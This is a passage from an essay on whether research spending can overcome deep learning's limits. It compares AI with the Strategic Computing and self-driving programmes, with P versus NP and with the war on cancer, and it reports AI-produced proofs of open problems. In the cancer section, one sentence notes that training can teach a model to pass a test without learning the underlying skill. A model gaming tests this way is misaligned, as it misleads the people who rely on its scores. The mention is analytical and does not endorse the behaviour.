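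| Cyc, from 1984 | About $200 million | Enough hand-written common sense for the system to learn the rest by reading | Millions of written facts and rules and some commercial uses, but people still had to supply most of the knowledge |
| Self-driving cars, from 2009 | More than $100 billion by 2022 | Cars that need no driver, which several companies promised by about 2020 | Paid driverless rides in several cities, more than 400,000 a week at Waymo alone in early 2026 |

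The only programme to come near its goal cost about 100 times as much as any of the others. That fits the view that enough money eventually brings success, but it is only one case. The programme also ran years late, and its service still covers chosen areas rather than every road.

DARPA's driverless vehicle of the 1980s managed only low speeds on test roads. Besides more funding, later cars had far better sensors, faster chips and deep learning, and other industries had paid for much of that. A larger DARPA budget could hardly have bought all of these advances in 1985. University work on vehicle navigation from that period also fed into later driverless cars, long after the programme had ended, so anyone comparing spending with results in 1993 would have missed some of the benefit.

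Money was probably necessary to develop robotaxis, but companies with similar resources got different results. Waymo kept expanding. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise, then stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024 after a serious accident and the loss of its California permits.

The four programmes are famous cases, not a random sample, and three of them date from the 1980s and relied largely on programmed logic rather than deep learning. They are therefore poor evidence about the return on research spending today, but they show that a large budget and a clear goal are not enough to ensure progress.

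### Money follows promise

Comparing spending with progress makes spending look more productive than it is, because investors put money into research that already looks promising. If a lab demonstrates a much better model and then raises three times as much money, the next improvement might have come without the extra money, but in a simple comparison it would look like a result of the funding. Investors also tend to leave fields that stall, so the best-funded problems will often be the ones that would have progressed anyway.

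The opposite bias is also possible. Chipmakers hired more researchers partly because each doubling had become harder, which makes effort look less productive than it would be on a problem of constant difficulty.

In AI, progress clearly influences effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that the labs' funding depends largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on "managing investor expectations and showing revenue growth". Effort also rises inside the labs as the models improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

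This weakens the argument that today's spending is itself a reason to expect success. The spending shows that many investors expect success, and some have studied the technology closely, but their expectations rest largely on recent progress that everyone else can see. Treating the progress and the spending as separate evidence would count much of it twice. Rivalry can also drive spending, as when Japan's plans helped persuade the US government to fund Strategic Computing.

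### Whether language models crowd out other research

A popular method may draw people away from the work needed for the next advance. In June 2024, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its best models, which led other labs to do the same, and that excitement over language models had drawn attention and resources away from everything else.

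The complaint about secrecy is plausible, because labs that don't publish will repeat one another's experiments and failures, which lowers λ. Labs also have reasons to become more secretive. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Preserving a competitive advantage came up as a motive in 12 interviews.

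In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tracked the mix of topics in AI papers and found that its diversity had recently stopped growing. They also found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities did but had more influence. This supports the general worry that the field has narrowed, but it can't support Chollet's charge against OpenAI, because the study came out more than two years before ChatGPT. Deep learning had already begun to dominate by then.

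Research on alternatives can grow even as its share of the field shrinks. If 50 of 100 research teams pursue alternatives, and the field then grows to 400 teams with only a fifth pursuing them, the number of such teams rises from 50 to 80. They may still find it harder to hire good people or get chips, because the labs building language models can pay more for both. To estimate a delay of five to ten years, Chollet would have had to know what the researchers drawn away from alternatives would have discovered, and he had no way to measure that.

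The size of the loss also depends on whether the neglected work is essential. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

They use this to show what happens when AI speeds up only one part of research, but the arithmetic also applies to a field that funds only one part. Suppose both efficiencies start at 1, which makes A 0.5. If the field improves A₂ a hundredfold and neglects A₁, overall efficiency rises only to 0.99. Improving each tenfold would have raised it to 5. A narrow field loses a lot of progress if Chollet is right that language models lack something essential, but much less if better language models can supply what is missing.

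Investors have since begun to fund some of the alternatives. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, roughly what Strategic Computing spent in ten years, without adjusting for inflation. A company with no product probably couldn't have raised so much without the boom in language models, so the boom has probably brought money to their competitors as well. But the new money can't make up for the years that researchers had already spent on language models. World models like AMI Labs' are also deep networks, so funding them does little for researchers who think the field needs something other than deep learning.

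## P versus NP as a comparison

People who doubt that enough effort will solve a problem can cite P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Many of the field's best researchers have tried to solve it, but nobody has succeeded.

### Easy to check, perhaps hard to find

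Suppose a dinner host has three rules. Anna or Ben must come, Carl must come if Anna does, and Ben and Carl must not both come. Inviting Anna and Carl but not Ben obeys all three, and anyone can check that in seconds. With 100 possible guests and more complicated rules, a proposed guest list is still easy to check, but there are 2^100 possible lists. A computer that tried a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

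The satisfiability problem is to determine whether there is a way to make a set of yes-or-no choices that obeys every rule in a given list. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Cook showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. So P equals NP if and only if there is a fast method for satisfiability that works for every possible list of rules.

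Most theorists think they differ. To prove it, someone has to rule out every method that anyone could ever devise.

### Three barriers

Theorists have proved that three whole families of arguments cannot settle the question.

**Relativization.** In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a black box that instantly answers questions of one fixed kind. They found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. Many standard arguments, such as having one program simulate another and then do the opposite, work equally well with any oracle. No such argument can prove that P and NP differ, because it would also prove that they differ with the oracle that makes them equal.

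**Natural proofs.** Another plan was to find a property that many functions have but no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can easily recognise from a function's table of values. If satisfiability had the property, it would have no small circuit, so P and NP would differ. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out in 1994 that cryptographers believe some small circuits produce values that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The property would be such a test, so it doesn't exist if the cryptographers are right.

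**Algebrization.** Around 1990 theorists found arguments that relativization does not cover. They turned logical formulas into polynomials and used the polynomials' values at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008 Scott Aaronson, who later debated scaling with Pinker, and Avi Wigderson studied oracles that also answer questions about such polynomials. The newer arguments still hold with these oracles, but the answer to P versus NP again depends on the oracle, so these arguments alone cannot settle it.

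These are built-in limits in the strict sense, because any argument in one of these families fails, however long or clever it is. The limit on natural proofs, though, depends on an unproved assumption. Nobody has proved anything comparable about deep learning as a whole. The theorems about neural networks cover narrower cases, such as a network with one layer of adjustable weights or a transformer that answers in a single pass.

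The barriers leave other methods open, but researchers have made little progress with them. In 2010 Ryan Williams used a new technique to prove a limit on what one kind of circuit can compute, but that kind is much weaker than the kind P versus NP requires. In 2016 three mathematicians showed that one version of a promising geometric approach cannot work.

### Forecasts and waiting times

The computer scientist William Gasarch published his third poll on P versus NP in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019. The first poll had 100 respondents, the second had 152 and the third had 124.

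| Share of respondents who think that | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and NP differ | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| someone will settle the question before 2100 | 62% | 53% | 66% |
| nobody ever will | 5% | 3% | 9% |

The rise in optimism after 2012 amazed Gasarch, who knew of little or no progress in between. Part of the rise may be due to his switch to an online questionnaire, which pushed people towards a definite answer. Of the respondents he knew had thought seriously about the problem, 55% expected an answer before 2100, compared with 69% of the others. In the first poll, 17 of the 100 respondents wrongly expected an answer by 2019.

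One respondent, Hal Gabow, expected a solution by 2029 because too many smart people were working on the problem for it to stay unsolved. Gasarch asked in reply whether this argument from effort meant that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, would be solved soon too.

Other conjectures give some idea of how long such problems take. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a list of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share S still open t years after someone posed them fits

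S = 2^(−t/117)

so half of them fall within 117 years. By this formula 72% of conjectures are still open after 55 years, the age of P versus NP in 2026. Its long resistance is therefore quite ordinary for a famous conjecture. The formula also gives a 38% chance that a problem open in 2019 would fall by 2100, well below the share of poll respondents who expected it.

In an exponential pattern like this, a conjecture that has gone unsolved for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. Lance Fortnow, another respondent, told Gasarch that he would always predict a solution 50 years in the future, for much the same reason.

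The data are thin for the last hundred years, and they cover only conjectures that people remember. As Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short. Especially hard problems may also become famous, which would have the opposite effect. The single curve also can't show whether waits shortened as the number of mathematicians grew, which someone would want to know when forecasting from effort.

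None of the claimed solutions to P versus NP has settled the question, and counting them doesn't show which answer is right. Gerhard Woeginger's list of claims had 116 entries by September 2016. Ken Regan, writing in 2020 on the blog he shares with Richard Lipton, counted 62 claims that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. He suggested that it may be easier to imagine having found one method that works than to rule out infinitely many.

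### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers can point to the brain as proof that intelligence is physically possible. No example could confirm the side most theorists favour in P versus NP, because it holds that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. Finding such an algorithm would show that P equals NP, but even a proof that they are equal might not provide one. Donald Knuth reminded Gasarch that for some families of problems, mathematicians have proved that a fast method exists without knowing what it is.

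Partial success also means different things in the two fields. A chatbot that answers 90% of questions correctly is useful, and its developers can measure whether the next version reaches 92%. But a proof that covers 90% of possible algorithms leaves P versus NP open. Theorists count ruling out a technique as progress, although Gasarch writes that his friends and family laugh when he tells them this.

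AI developers can try an idea on a small network and see results within days. Someone working on P versus NP cannot run an experiment to show whether an approach is getting closer to a solution. It is hard to build a career on such work, and few people work on the problem full time. András Salamon told Gasarch that he aimed to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P equalled NP. By contrast, the leading AI labs employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars a year.

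The long failure to resolve P versus NP is weak evidence that AI's measurable failures will persist. It is more relevant to the missing ideas that Benson-Tilsen worries about, since researchers can't measure progress on those either. Bergal likewise applies the conjecture data only to theoretical AI problems that resemble mathematical ones.

### Solving the cases people have

Satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, yet engineers routinely solve huge cases of it to check circuits and test software. A modern solver makes a guess, such as inviting Anna, and follows the consequences. If they clash, for example because Carl would have to both come and stay away, the solver works out which guesses caused the clash and adds a rule against repeating them. If inviting Anna was the only cause, the new rule eliminates half of all possible guest lists. Such solvers can often handle practical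 cases with tens of thousands of choices and sometimes millions of rules.

The same has happened with other problems in NP. The mathematician Bill Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours is roughly a 3 followed by 211,761 zeros, so they used the structure of the problem to rule out most tours without checking them individually.

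None of this changes the worst case. William Hoza pointed out to Gasarch that solvers are not good at breaking RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Cryptographers choose problems to be hard, whereas problems from industry or nature usually have structure that solvers can exploit. Paul Beame added that solvers are brittle and fail even on some practical examples with short solutions. He also said that competition organisers tend to drop examples that no solver can handle, which makes solvers look better than they are.

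The success of solvers supports the optimists about AI because it fits Zhao's distinction between worst cases and typical ones. But the solvers' brittleness gives critics a reason to distrust AI models' high scores on familiar tests. Anyone can also check a solver's guest list against the rules, while there may be no such check for a model's medical or legal advice.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach?

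Some cognitive scientists apply complexity theory to AI directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can build human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, for which

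Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If B contains 100 behaviours and B_s contains 5 of them, a random choice from B looks human 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by only a small margin ε(n), and she needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

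The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The solver receives random yes-or-no questions with their answers. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must say which.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the puzzle's examples and test each program it produced on fresh ones. If any program beat chance, a perfect one must exist, and if none did, there almost certainly isn't one. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, which is impossible if NP contains problems that no fast method can solve, even using random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the next few decades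 can be at best a "decoy", which will be wrong in exponentially many situations however human it seems.

Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but those in the puzzle can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method might learn from the first kind and fail on the second, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always follow the rules, so a learner can ignore most other moves.

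Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to image classification. Its mathematics uses no facts about people, so it would equally prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks had learned to classify well by 2012. It would even prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every function that some short, fast program computes. Theorists have known this in outline since the 1980s, and Zhao's encryption example illustrates it. To apply this result to human behaviour, one would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Satisfiability, for example, is hard in general, but each of the dinner rules mentions only two guests, and fast methods exist for rules of that kind however many guests there are.

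Van Rooij and colleagues also argued that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia because their data are messy. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes her task easier in some ways but harder in another, because she must handle any source of data. The proof therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing to unlearnable things that people do, such as encrypting messages with a secret key. People do long calculations on paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include those written steps. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. He claims only that it is still an open question whether learning such behaviour is feasible. His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, and it also undermines the further claim by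 van Rooij and colleagues that engineers can't build human-level language or perception separately.

### What AI has done with open problems

AI systems have begun to prove conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. The first results were modest. Scientific American reported that AI had mostly helped by searching the literature on the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input.

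A larger claim followed in August 2026, when Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used language models to prove that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Scientific American reported that they confirmed the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step.

On 1 September OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the six Millennium Prize problems still open, including P versus NP. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once. After about 88 hours they had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, can break down when a smooth force drives the fluid. By OpenAI's figures, which Willison quotes on his weblog, the proof took about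 130 billion output tokens. The other problems took another 170 billion, but the company announced no solution to P versus NP.

The same model made much more progress on some problems than on others in the same week. One reason is that people had already done much of the work on Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

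According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code states the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released. The proof covers only half of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem, and it builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The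 physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished this half by the 1990s, so a shortage of people may have held it up. He expects the other half to take much longer, because there is no similar work to start from.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same day, he and Buckmaster claimed that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to check that this statement is the real problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the two teams had reported making that check for either proof, though the mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% sure of the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle &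 fluid equations*, by contrast, says that specialists had certified the Riemann proof but that no outsider had checked the Navier–Stokes proof.

If the results on Navier–Stokes and Riemann hold, they came sooner than past waiting times would suggest. At a half-life of 117 years, the chance that at least one of six open conjectures would be resolved within three months is below 1%. Gasarch's reply to Gabow would also look weaker than it did in 2019.

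Proof is a favourable case for AI, as Zhao's ranking of tasks implies. Finding proofs is a P versus NP problem, since checking a proof is quick but deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is as hard as satisfiability. Like a satisfiability solver, a model can succeed on many cases that interest people without having a fast method for all of them.

Mathematicians have also learned little from the OpenAI proof so far. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. Oliver Friedman, one of Gasarch's respondents, had predicted that a neural network would settle P versus NP with this kind of proof, which people could verify line by line without any sense of why it was true. Until people understand the new proofs better, it will be hard to say whether the proofs contain the kind of new concepts that Benson-Tilsen doubted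 language models would produce.

The claim closest to P versus NP concerns satisfiability. Under the exponential time hypothesis, when each rule involves at most three choices, the worst cases with n choices take at least c^n steps, for some number c above 1. In October OpenAI claimed to have found a faster algorithm, which would disprove the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are to lead a review of the proof with Ryan Williams, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

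If the proof is right, theorists had long relied on a false belief about what computers can't do. Other limits rest on similar beliefs, including Merrill and Sabharwal's claim about what a transformer can't do in one pass. P versus NP would remain open, though. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would disprove the hypothesis but would still need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 choices. The three barriers also apply to proofs by machines, so a model that settles P versus NP will have to find an argument that avoids all three.

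## Cancer research as a comparison

P versus NP has never attracted much money or many full-time researchers. Cancer research has had plenty of both for more than half a century, yet nobody has found a general cure. Cancer research therefore gives a stronger reason than P versus NP to doubt that spending will overcome the limits of deep learning.

### What the United States spent

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. After Congress agreed, Nixon called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon" in his *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* (1971). He signed the National Cancer Act that December. According to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he described the commitment as a "war on cancer".

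Nixon was more cautious than the slogan suggests. Two weeks before the Moon comparison, he had called biomedical research "notoriously unpredictable" in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* and asked for patience during a wait of unknown length.

The Act gave new powers to the National Cancer Institute, the government agency that funds much of the country's cancer research. The institute's budget more than doubled in two years. In the table, the figures for 1971 and 1973 come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the institute's parent body, and the others come from the institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President’s Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*.

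| Fiscal year | Budget, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| 1971 | $0.23 billion |
| 1973 | $0.49 billion |
| 1980 | $1.00 billion |
| 1990 | $1.66 billion |
| 2000 | $3.33 billion |
| 2003 | $4.62 billion |
| 2013 | $5.07 billion |
| 2026 | $7.35 billion |

The National Cancer Institute received $181.6 billion between 1938 and 2025, nearly all of it after the National Cancer Act of 1971. *Curing cancer or curbing immigration*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cancer Letter, puts US investment since 1971 at about $322 billion, adjusted for inflation, and links it to more than 100 cancer drugs. Drug companies, charities and other governments spent a great deal more.

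However, slides from the National Cancer Institute show that its 2024 budget bought 15% less research than its 2003 budget. A cancer centre director argues in The Cancer Letter's *An opportunity for Trump* (2025) that the budget should have kept doubling as it did in earlier decades, which would have brought it to $36.7 billion. The extra money might have led to more cures. But people can blame any failure on too little money, because nobody knows how much would have been enough. Cotton-Barratt's formula starts from the same uncertainty about how much is needed.

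### Cures, deaths and survival

The effort has not produced a general cure or made cancer rarer. The centre director notes that Americans over 55 get cancer at about the same rate as in 1975, and that the rate among people under 50 has been rising for more than two decades.

Deaths give a better result, but only after adjusting for the growth and aging of the population. About 360,000 Americans died of cancer in 1976, and the American Cancer Society expects about 626,000 to die of it in 2026. But the death rate, calculated as if the mix of ages had stayed the same, peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). That is a fall of about 1.3% a year.

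The verdict also depends on when progress is judged. In 1986, when the cancer death rate was still rising, John Bailar and Elaine Smith used that rate to conclude in *Progress against Cancer?* that decades of work focused largely on treatment had been a qualified failure. They recommended more effort on prevention. The death rate began a long decline five years later.

Survival figures look even better. Seven in ten patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s, according to Rebecca Siegel of the American Cancer Society in a news release quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The society's annual study, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), shows that the gains since the mid-1990s have been uneven.

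| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Five-year survival, diagnoses in 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63% | 70% |
| Myeloma, a blood cancer | 32% | 62% |
| Melanoma that has spread to distant organs | 16% | 35% |
| Liver cancer | 7% | 22% |
| Lung cancer that has spread to distant organs | 2% | 10% |

Five-year survival rates can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years. If a scan finds it when he is 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. Death rates avoid this problem.

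### Where the saved lives came from

*Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the prevention of 4.8 million deaths since 1991 to reduced smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but its summary does not give separate figures for each. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) estimated separate figures for five common cancers in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*. For breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, they simulated the US population with no advances, with new treatments alone, and with both new treatments and screening. They credited treatment with the deaths it would have prevented alone, and screening with the additional deaths prevented when it was included.

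| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Prevention or screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |

Reduced smoking accounts for 57% of the 5.94 million deaths averted, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. If lung cancer is excluded, treatment's share rises to about 46%. The five cancers Goddard and colleagues modeled cause only 42% of cancer deaths and do not include pancreatic, liver or ovarian cancer.

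So the largest single gain came from avoiding the disease. In 1964, seven years before the war on cancer began, the US Surgeon General warned that smoking causes lung cancer. The gain then depended on people quitting or never starting, so we can't credit most of those lives to the research funding that followed the Act. AI developers can also avoid a failure without fixing its cause, for example by sending a model's arithmetic to a calculator.

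### A drug and the resistance it exposed

Treatment has worked best where researchers found a single cause and a way to block it. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the bone marrow makes far too many white blood cells. In nearly every patient, the same two chromosomes have swapped pieces, joining a gene called BCR to one called ABL. The ABL protein normally switches on and off as it signals cells to divide, but the fused protein stays on.

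The protein gets its energy from ATP, a molecule that fits into a pocket on the protein's surface. Imatinib, a drug that Brian Druker and the company now called Novartis developed in the 1990s, blocks that pocket. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. US regulators approved the drug in 2001, and in a later trial about 83% of the patients who started on it were alive after ten years.

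The leukaemia came back in some patients, especially those with advanced disease. In 2001 Charles Sawyers's group in Los Angeles studied nine of them and found that six had the same mutation, T315I. It replaces one building block of the protein with a bulkier one, which stops imatinib from fitting but still leaves room for ATP. The other three patients' cells had made extra copies of the fused gene.

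A rough calculation shows why this was likely to happen. Suppose a patient has N leukaemia cells, and a fraction u of them carry a particular resistance mutation by chance. The number of cells that can survive the drug is then

R = N × u

If a patient has 10^12 cancer cells (N) and one in a billion (u) carries a mutation that resists a drug, about 1,000 resistant cells exist before the first dose. If a second drug fails only against a different, independent and equally rare mutation, the expected number of cells that resist both is N × u², or 0.000001. On these assumptions, the two drugs together would almost always leave no surviving cancer cells.

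The next drugs did not meet that condition. Dasatinib (2006) and nilotinib (2007) worked against most of the mutations that cause resistance to imatinib, but none of the three drugs worked against the T315I mutation. Chemists designed ponatinib, approved in 2012, to fit around the bulkier building block that T315I introduces. Ponatinib also caused dangerous blockages in arteries, and its maker briefly stopped selling it in the United States in 2013. Asciminib, approved in 2021, attaches to a different part of the protein than the earlier drugs do.

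Resistance of this kind is a secondary obstacle. Doctors knew that cancers often become resistant to drugs, but nobody could have designed a drug against the T315I mutation until imatinib had killed the cells that lacked it. Each new obstacle affected fewer patients than the one before. Even so, most patients are not cured in the strict sense. About half of those who respond very well and then stop treatment relapse, though restarting the drug usually controls the disease again.

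### The same strategy in a brain tumour

Glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain cancer in adults, seemed to offer a similar target. In about half of these tumours, the cells carry extra copies of the gene for EGFR, another protein that tells cells to divide. Erlotinib, a drug against EGFR, was already in use and helps some people with lung cancer. A trial published in 2009 compared erlotinib with older chemotherapy in 110 patients whose glioblastoma had returned. After six months, the tumour had not grown in 11% of the patients taking erlotinib and 24% of those on chemotherapy.

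Little erlotinib reaches the brain, because the walls of the blood vessels there keep many substances out. Neighbouring cells in the same tumour can also depend on different growth signals, so blocking one signal leaves cells that depend on others alive. A 2014 laboratory study found that some tumour cells lost their extra EGFR genes when exposed to erlotinib, then regained them after the drug was withdrawn. These obstacles appeared together, before the drug had produced much benefit. For comparison, adding the chemotherapy drug temozolomide to radiotherapy raised typical survival from 12.1 to 14.6 months in a 2005 trial.

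Experts can mistake a difficult target for an impossible one, as they did with a third protein, KRAS. Researchers linked it to human cancer in the early 1980s and for decades called it "undruggable" because its surface seemed to have no pocket where a drug could bind. In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory found one in a mutant form of the protein, and in 2021 regulators approved sotorasib, a drug for that form. Overcoming the limit brought only a small benefit at first. In a later lung cancer trial, sotorasib held the disease back for 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 months for chemotherapy.

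### The Moon and the slums

Nixon compared cancer research to the Moon landings, but the engineers who planned the landings could already use Newton's laws to predict how a spacecraft would move. In 1971 nobody had yet identified a human gene that causes cancer. Nixon was optimistic partly because of research on viruses that cause cancer in animals, but viruses turned out to be a minor cause in people. The research was still useful, because scientists first found the ABL gene through a virus that gives mice leukaemia. Some of the money spent on looking for a cure thus helped to produce the science needed for one.

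The economist Richard Nelson drew a similar contrast in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, asking why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its slums. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he pointed out that medicine had advanced enormously while methods of educating children had hardly improved.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, argued that money affects progress, and that drug companies have neglected some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But he also argued that progress has been fastest in fields with a strong applied science behind them. Such a science tends to develop where people can change one thing at a time, get a clear result quickly and repeat it elsewhere. He thought that spending heavily on better practice was "a poor bet" where understanding is weak, and that the money should go into the missing science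 first, though even that may take a long time.

Education doesn't meet these conditions. A teaching method that works in an experimental school often doesn't work in others, because nobody knows which details made it succeed, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Medicine can often do better even without a theory. Sailors learned that limes prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because a lime is a well-defined treatment and the result was easy to see.

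Nelson's examples show how much a judgment of progress depends on whether it is measured by cures or by deaths prevented. In 2002 he listed breast cancer among the diseases without a cure, in contrast to testicular cancer and Hodgkin's lymphoma. That was fair, but Goddard and colleagues estimate that better treatment prevented 770,000 deaths from breast cancer between 1975 and 2020, far more than for any of the other four cancers they modelled.

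Deep learning resembles the use of limes against scurvy in that researchers have no complete theory of why large networks generalise as well as they do, but can measure precisely whether a change lowers the loss or solves more problems. According to Nelson, progress can build up under those conditions even while the theory is weak. AI is more like education on tasks where success is hard to define, such as giving good advice or choosing a promising research question. On those tasks, a benchmark score may be as poor a guide to how well a model works in everyday use as an experimental school's results are to what will work for other teachers.

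### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and a drug for one usually does nothing for the rest. Imatinib helps with several cancers that depend on similar proteins, but not with most others. Improving a language model, by contrast, tends to make it better at many tasks at once, so the same research effort helps with more problems. This supports the optimistic view that research can overcome deep learning's limits. But if Marcus is right that networks lack operations over variables, that single fault would also affect many tasks, and improving performance on each task separately would not remove it.

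Feedback is also much faster in AI than in cancer research. Imatinib was quick for a cancer drug, reaching the market less than three years after the first patients took it in 1998. Even so, researchers needed another decade and a half to collect and publish the ten-year survival figures. An AI team can test a small network in days. But speed helps only when the test measures the right thing. Developers who want to know whether an AI system's research plans lead to good science may have to wait about as long as they would for a human scientist's plans, so the comparison favours the critics for that kind of work.

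Partial success earns money in both fields. Imatinib earned Novartis more than $4 billion a year at its peak without curing most of its users, and AI companies sell models that still make mistakes. Public cancer research is more exposed to politics. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Cancer Institute's budget by 37.3%, though Congress slightly raised it instead. AI labs depend on investors, who may lose patience. Revenue also directs research towards problems that customers will pay to solve, so a missing idea about intelligence could be neglected, as tropical diseases are, because too few customers would pay for the work. The funding comparison favours the optimists only slightly.

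The two fields differ most in how freely researchers can change what they study. An oncologist can't rebuild a patient to make the next drug easier to design, and has to kill the tumour without killing the person. The tumour also evolves during treatment, as the T315I cells did. AI engineers can copy a network, read every weight, retrain it from scratch or remove a part. A network's errors don't evolve to survive a fix, although training can teach a model to pass a test without learning the skill behind it. These differences are a strong reason to expect faster progress in AI than in cancer research. They do less to answer Benson-Tilsen's worry, because engineers still have to think of the right design.

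## What each AI technique solved and what it then revealed

Since the 1950s, solving one problem in AI has repeatedly revealed another. Critics of deep learning expect this to continue for a long time. Their opponents point out that many of the older problems have been solved.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

The first AI programs proved theorems and played games by searching. They tried the permitted steps, then the steps that could follow, until something worked. A programmer no longer had to know the solution, only the rules and how to recognise success.

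If there are b choices at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining

b^d

sequences. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and 2 trillion of eight. A computer 1,000 times faster looks fewer than two moves further ahead. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion.

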